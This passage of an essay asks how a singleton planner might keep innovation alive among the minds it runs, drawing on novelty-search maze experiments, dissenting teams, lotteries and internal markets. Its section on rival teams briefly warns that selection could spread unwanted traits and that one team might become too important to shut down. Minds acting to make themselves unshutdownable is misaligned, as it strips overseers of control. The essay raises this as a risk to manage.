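The advantage disappeared when the researchers opened the maze, because a robot could then finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about walls. The measure of novelty also mattered. When the program counted two robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, just 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Under that measure, a robot in a dead end counts as the same as one on the right path that is equally far from the goal.

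*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later found a similar pattern in harder enclosed mazes. Rewarding closeness to the goal never solved either of the two hardest mazes, while rewarding novelty solved them in 85 and 48 of 100 runs, respectively. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what would be expected from recent generations, solved them in 99 and 67.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty is simply a better search target than the stated goal. A search for novelty does not reward refining a solution once it finds one, so they suggest switching to the goal at that stage. They also doubt that the method would suit problems such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits what counts as new.

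Their experiments are evidence against relying on a single measure of progress, but not against a single planner, because one program ran each successful search, with one archive and no independent rivals. NEAT protects unusual networks from being crowded out too early, yet the search for the goal still failed. Variety among designs is not enough if the planner judges them by a misleading measure.

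Independent rivals who all pursued the goal directly would have had the same trouble. Some would eventually have succeeded by luck, as 3 of the 40 runs did. But failed runs lasted 250,000 trials, so pursuing the goal directly took more than three million trials for each success in the hard maze, compared with about 42,000 for the search for novelty.

The maze makes success too easy to recognize, because the program only had to check whether a robot had reached the goal. If the singleton judges success by counting battery materials, when it should also consider what its minds value, a search for novelty might only find more ways to pass the wrong test.

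### Dissenting teams, lotteries and internal markets

A planner that knows about these problems can try to correct them. It can fund teams that reject its assumptions, and give each team its own data and judges. If all the current engineers believe that more memory never hurts, the planner could revive copies of them from before they believed this. But it will mostly fund the kinds of dissent it can imagine.

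Lotteries can help with the rest by replacing some of an entrepreneur's stubbornness, but only if the planner funds the winners to the end without judging them again. Suppose a good idea requires ten steps and looks hopeless until the last one. If the planner holds a new lottery at every step and funds 5% of hopeless-looking projects each time, the idea has about one chance in ten trillion of surviving. If winning a single lottery pays for all ten steps, it has one chance in 20.

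The planner can also reward novelty directly, but designing minds is probably more like the open maze than the closed one. The planner would keep rewarding a mind that wrote nonsense in a different invented language every day, even though it was useless. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among variants that meet some minimum standard. The planner could require each version to pass its safety tests and find at least a few materials, then favour the most unusual of those that did. It would still have to choose a minimum that didn't exclude early versions that performed poorly but could lead to something better.

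Internal markets address the problem of dispersed knowledge. In the 1930s, the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them in a shortage and lowering them in a surplus. The singleton could do this with computing time. If its teams ask for 1.2 million hours and it has only a million, it raises the price until demand falls, without needing to know why any team wants the hours. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices to keep track of what each resource was worth. The singleton could also run a market in which minds bet on which version will do best, so that it learns from anyone who has good reason to disagree with its engineers.

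### When teams become rivals

A planner learns little from a team's bid for computing time if the team loses nothing by exaggerating. Teams have to care about what they spend, which usually means that those that spend well get more to spend later than those that spend badly. So the better an internal market works, the more its teams have to compete for real resources.

Suppose two teams start with equal budgets, and the planner lets each reinvest what it earns. If one team's budget grows 10% more than the other's in every round, it has 72% of the money after ten rounds and over 99% after 50. If teams also spend their budgets on making more copies of their own members, the process is selection among minds, and it can spread traits that help teams win budgets even if the planner never wanted those traits.

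The planner can weaken this link by letting teams spend their earnings on experiments but not on copies, by equalizing budgets every ten rounds, or by moving members of winning teams to other projects. Each limit has a drawback. For example, equalizing budgets discards some of the market's information about which teams are good, and a team that expects to lose its savings may spend them carelessly near the end of a period.

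Even without such limits, this is selection by a planner rather than open competition, because the planner can still end the contest. This would no longer hold if one team became too important for the planner to dare shut it down. The planner would be wise to equalize budgets well before any team controlled 99% of the total.

The variety of judges in an open market is the hardest feature for an internal market to reproduce. A company that one customer dislikes can sell to another with different tastes, but teams paid by the singleton must all please the singleton. The singleton could give each mind an income to spend on research it thinks worthwhile, which would create a million judges while keeping all copying under central control. This would lift part of the freeze, since teams would compete openly for customers, but the winners would gain income rather than descendants. The singleton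 would also have to tolerate some research it considers pointless, because if it vetoed every project it disliked, the minds could choose only among projects it had approved.
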